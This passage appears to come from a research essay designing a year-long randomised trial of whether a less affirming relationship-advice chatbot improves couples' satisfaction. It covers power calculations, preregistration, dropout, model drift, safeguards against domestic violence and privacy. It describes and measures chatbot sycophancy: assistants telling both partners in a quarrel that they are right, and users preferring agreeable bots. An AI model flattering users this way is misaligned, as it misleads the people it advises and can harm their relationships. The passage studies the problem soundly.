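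One company's logs don't include advice from its competitors' chatbots. In the five-day trial of relationship advice, *Tailored to you*, the Google DeepMind team adjusted for participants' use of other AI systems and found that its results held. Over a year, this adjustment could mislead, because the treatment itself may lead people to use other chatbots. For example, the less affirming assistant might annoy Hannah, so she asks a more flattering chatbot about her quarrels instead. The researchers should ask about other chatbots every month and report the answers for each group, but not adjust for them.

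### How many people

The smallest effect of interest is d = 0.10. A loss of this size would put about 12% of users below the low-satisfaction line instead of 10%. This threshold is stricter than the 0.15 used earlier for satisfaction with social life in general, because a relationship with a partner usually matters more and a slightly blunter assistant does users little harm. An effect of this size is also realistic. Zhao and colleagues planned their trial to detect effects of 0.3 or more, and the effect they found on loneliness was 0.10.

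Power is the chance that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if it exists. For 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. For d = 0.20, the formula gives 392 people per group. For d = 0.10, it gives 1,568, because halving the effect size quadruples the required sample.

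A survey at the start reduces this number. Much of the variation in December's satisfaction was already there in January, and adjusting for the January score removes it. If the two scores correlate at r = 0.7:

1,568 × (1 − r²) = 1,568 × 0.51 ≈ 800

If 25% of people drop out, the researchers must recruit 800 / 0.75, or about 1,070 people. The correlation of 0.7 is an assumption they should check in a pilot. With a correlation of 0.5, they would have to recruit 1,568 after all.

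A trial of this size could still fail to show that an effect is too small to matter. To have an 80% chance of ruling out effects of 0.10 in either direction when the true effect is zero, the researchers need a slightly different formula:

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / d²

This gives about 1,710 people per group, or 1,170 after the same two adjustments. The table lists the results and adds the encouraged group, for which d is 0.03.

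| Purpose | Per group, before adjustment | Per group, with starting scores and 25% dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Detect d = 0.20 | 392 | 270 |
| Detect d = 0.10 | 1,568 | 1,070 |
| Rule out effects of 0.10 or more | 1,710 | 1,170 |
| Detect d = 0.10 among the 30% whom encouragement changes | 17,400 | 11,850 |
| Rule out effects of 0.10 or more among that 30% | 19,000 | 12,950 |

With take-up of 17.1%, as in the healthcare experiment, detecting d = 0.10 would require about 53,600 people per group before adjustment. If encouragement changed the behaviour of 60% of people, about 4,360 per group would be enough. Spending money on better encouragement may therefore achieve more than spending it on recruiting.

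The researchers settle on 1,200 couples in each group. This is enough to compare the two assistants, but for encouragement the trial could detect only an effect of about 0.31 or larger among the people who changed. They therefore add 11,800 users each to the usual and encouraged groups. These users answer only the satisfaction questions, at the start and at month 12, and their partners take no part. The comparison for encouragement uses everyone's month-12 score. The whole trial has 27,200 users, a little more than twice as many as the French one.

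### Rules fixed in advance

Fréget and colleagues registered their trial two days before its start date, in *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), and specified the main equation in their plan. The year-long trial can use the same form:

final satisfaction = constant + β × (assigned group) + γ × (starting satisfaction) + other starting characteristics + other influences

Here β is the intention-to-treat effect. The registration permits this analysis for each of the two comparisons, and four others:

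- the same comparison without any adjustment
- the same analysis of the partner's score
- a test of whether the effect is smaller than 0.10 (0.03 for encouragement)
- a separate estimate for users who were in the least satisfied quarter at the start

The team may publish any other findings, but only as exploratory. The two main comparisons concern different claims, so the team tests each separately at the 5% level. This gives a nearly 10% chance that at least one will be significant by luck.

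**Dropout.** Keeping dropout to 25% over a year would be difficult. Kirk and colleagues kept 91% of the people who began their four weeks of conversations, but Zhang and colleagues reached only 37% of their Character.AI users after a year. At that rate, the trial would need about 2,350 couples per group. The researchers should collect several ways of contacting each person and pay participants for every survey, at the same rate in all groups.

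A difference in dropout between groups is a bigger problem than dropout itself. Suppose 80% of the less affirming group answer the last surveys, compared with 75% of the usual group. We can't tell whether the extra people are the happiest or the unhappiest. Fréget and colleagues planned to handle this with Lee bounds. The method would remove one-sixteenth of the less affirming group's answers, first the highest and then the lowest, and recalculate the effect each time. If scores follow a bell curve, each removal shifts the group's average by about 0.13 standard deviations. An estimate of 0.10 would then have bounds of −0.03 and 0.23, so the trial could not show whether the effect was positive or negative. Using the starting scores narrows the bounds somewhat. The researchers should also offer a random sample of dropouts a larger payment for one last short survey.

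**Separation.** Couples who separate stay in the study as two individuals. For the primary outcome, the researchers average the user's last three ratings before the separation, so the break-up itself counts neither for nor against the assistant. If Hannah rates her relationship 3 out of 7 all spring and leaves in June, her score is 3, the same as if she had stayed and remained just as unhappy.

This rule is wrong if the relationship would have improved by December. To see how much the assigned score matters, the researchers repeat the analysis twice, first giving separated users an average score and then a score two standard deviations below average. If 10% of one group and 8% of the other separate, switching between these scores changes the result by only about 0.04 standard deviations (0.02 × 2). The researchers report separations, fear and both partners' well-being alongside the main result.

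### The assistant will not stay the same

Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behavior on a scale from 1 to 10. The scores rose by 0.95 points a year. If a trial defines its treatment as a named model, nobody may be using that model by the end of the year.

The registration should therefore define the treatment by the assistants' behaviour. Every week, the researchers give both assistants the same 500 invented quarrels, each told once from each person's side, and count how often each assistant tells both people they are right. The usual assistant's rate can be whatever the public product's rate is that week, but the less affirming assistant's rate must be no more than a third of that.

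If the rates start at 45% and 15%, the gap is 30 points. If the developer makes its public product half as sycophantic in July, the rates fall to 22.5% and 7.5%, and the gap shrinks to 15 points. Averaged over the year, the gap is three-quarters of its original size. If the effect shrinks in proportion, a d of 0.10 becomes 0.075, and the trial needs nearly 1.8 times as many people to detect it. Users who stop using the assistant dilute the effect in the same way. Of the 439 people whom Zhang and colleagues reached after a year, 108 had stopped using Character.AI.

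The researchers could avoid updates by running an open model on their own servers, as Kirk and colleagues did. But over a year, participants would notice that free chatbots elsewhere had improved, and many would leave. The researchers would do better to accept the updates, monitor the gap, and recruit some extra couples in case it narrows.

Changing affirmation alone is also difficult. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted their model to seek a closer relationship with users, its score on a sycophancy test rose from 36.9% at the coldest setting to 88.6% at the warmest. A team that reduces affirmation may therefore reduce warmth by accident. Ibrahim and colleagues checked their chatbots by testing them before the study, having a language model judge a sample of the conversations, and asking participants what the chatbots were like. The year-long trial should repeat all three checks monthly and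 include warmth and usefulness in them.

Users may also undo the treatment by asking the assistant to take their side. Kirk and colleagues simulated users who asked for a different style partway through a conversation. Models given only written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while those with an internal adjustment shifted by less than a quarter of a point. A developer should therefore change the model itself rather than rely on written instructions.

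A pilot can reveal unexpected problems. The DeepMind team ran a two-day pilot with 119 people before their five-day trial and found that the chatbot sometimes made conversations more emotional. They then rewrote the instructions for every version of the chatbot.

### What only a company can do

An independent team could recruit 3,600 couples, but it could not alter a commercial assistant for them or see how they used it. Companies can do both on a far larger scale. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (2025) describes randomised experiments in which an online retailer tested AI features on groups of 30,000 to 13 million people.

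The retailer could measure success from its own sales records, but no chatbot company has a record of whether Joel is happy. The need to survey users and get their consent therefore limits the size of an advice trial far more than the technology does. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), a joint project of OpenAI and MIT, used software to analyse more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations for emotional content but surveyed just over 4,000 users.

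A company also has an interest in the result. In Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison of three chatbots, most people chose to continue with the agreeable one, so a company that makes its chatbot less affirming may lose customers. The contract should give outside researchers the assignment list, the survey answers and the right to publish whatever they find. The company should be able to stop the trial for safety reasons, but not because users in the less affirming group are cancelling their subscriptions. The cancellation figures are worth publishing too, because developers will want to know how many subscribers they might lose by making the same change.

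Volunteers will not be typical users. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users to find 625 participants. The company can at least compare its volunteers with other users on age, frequency of use and the kinds of advice they seek, and the researchers can report the differences.

### Safeguards and stopping rules

Before contacting any partner, the researchers ask the user in private about fear, threats and injuries. They do not enrol anyone who reports these, because a violent partner could learn from the invitation that the user has been seeking advice. They offer these users contacts for specialist help instead. The suggestion given to the encouraged group refers to "someone you trust" and never to the partner, since a relationship can become frightening after the trial begins.

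All three assistants use the same filter for dangerous replies. Kirk and colleagues debriefed participants every week and gave them a button that ended the conversation and alerted the researchers. Participants pressed it only for technical problems, but a year-long trial with thousands of couples will produce real emergencies, so it needs trained staff on call.

An independent board, including a specialist in domestic violence, reviews each group's results after four and eight months. If the board used the ordinary 5% test each time, the chance of a false alarm by the end of the year would be about 11%. It should therefore end the trial early for a benefit only if p is below 0.001. For serious harm it should act on weaker evidence, say p below 0.01, because missing a real harm is worse than stopping the trial unnecessarily. If 24 of 1,200 users in one group and 48 of 1,200 in another had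 become afraid of their partner, p would be about 0.004, and the board would pause recruitment and investigate. It would also have to check reports of threats and injuries, because an assistant might have helped some users recognise a fear they already had.

### People who appear in the conversations

Joel has agreed to take part, but his mother has not, and Hannah often discusses her with the chatbot. Fréget and colleagues avoided this consent problem by not collecting conversations. Participants kept a private count of the days on which they had talked to AI, so the researchers could not see what it had told them. A count would not be enough for this trial, because researchers need to know whether an assistant took the user's side.

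As a compromise, software inside the company's systems could read each conversation about a relationship and send researchers only a few codes, such as the date, whether the assistant endorsed the user's behaviour, and whether it suggested apologising, waiting or leaving. Software makes mistakes, so trained staff could check the codes by reading conversations from a few hundred users who gave separate permission, after the company had replaced names, places and jobs. Even then, an unusual story may identify someone, so the researchers should not publish or quote these conversations.

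The researchers should also keep each partner's answers private from the other. If Hannah learned that Joel had rated the relationship at 2 out of 7, the study could cause a quarrel. The researchers should use separate accounts and never send a reminder that reveals either partner's answers. The DeepMind team let participants have their data deleted after the debriefing. Each partner should be able to delete their own answers without the other finding out.

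### A panel alongside the trial

Researchers cannot assign people to use a chatbot for hours every night, to be in a frightening relationship, or to fall in love with a companion app. A panel run alongside the trial therefore follows people who are already in these situations. It recruits heavy users, people who decline randomisation, and users whom the trial turned away for their safety. Those turned away join alone, and only if a specialist adviser agrees that they can answer safely. All panel members complete the same monthly surveys as trial participants and can choose to share dated logs. The panel continues for two years after the trial ends.

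The panel has all the weaknesses of observational research, but the trial can help measure them. Within the usual group, some users will get more affirmation than others. The researchers can analyse this variation with the panel's methods and compare the estimate with the randomised result. Suppose they estimate that extra affirmation equal to the gap between the two assistants lowers satisfaction by 0.30, while the trial shows a loss of 0.05. The other 0.25 is then probably due to confounders and reverse causation, and similar figures for heavy users would be suspect for the same reason.

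### What each pattern of results would mean

In the table, "more satisfied" means the 95% interval excludes zero. "No difference that matters" means the 90% interval lies within ±0.10 for the less affirming assistant, or ±0.03 for encouragement.

| Less affirming group, compared with usual | Encouraged group, compared with usual | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Users and partners more satisfied | Unclear | Affirmation harms relationships, and developers have good reason to reduce it. Whether people should consult a chatbot at all remains open. |
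| No difference that matters for users, partners more satisfied | Any result | Partners bear the cost of affirmation, and studies that survey only users will miss it. |
| Users less satisfied, partners more satisfied | Any result | Less affirmation helps one partner at the other's expense. Reports of fear and control may show whether users are giving way too often. |
| No difference that matters for users or partners | Users more satisfied | The assistant's tone matters little on average, but consulting it instead of people does harm. |
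| No difference that matters for users or partners | Users less satisfied | For these users, the chatbot is better for the relationship than the people they would otherwise ask. |
| No difference that matters for users or partners | No difference that matters | Neither change has an average effect large enough to matter within a year. Some users may still suffer serious harm. |
| Interval includes both 0 and 0.10 | Interval includes both 0 and 0.03 | Undecided. This is not evidence that the advice is safe. |
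| Users more satisfied in month 3, no difference that matters by months 10–12 | Any result | Affirmation does temporary harm, and users or couples adapt to it. |
| More separations, fewer people living in fear, well-being no lower | Any result | The additional break-ups probably did more good than harm. |
| Logs show that both assistants were equally affirming | Encouraged users consulted people no more often | The trial did not test either claim, whatever the satisfaction scores show. |
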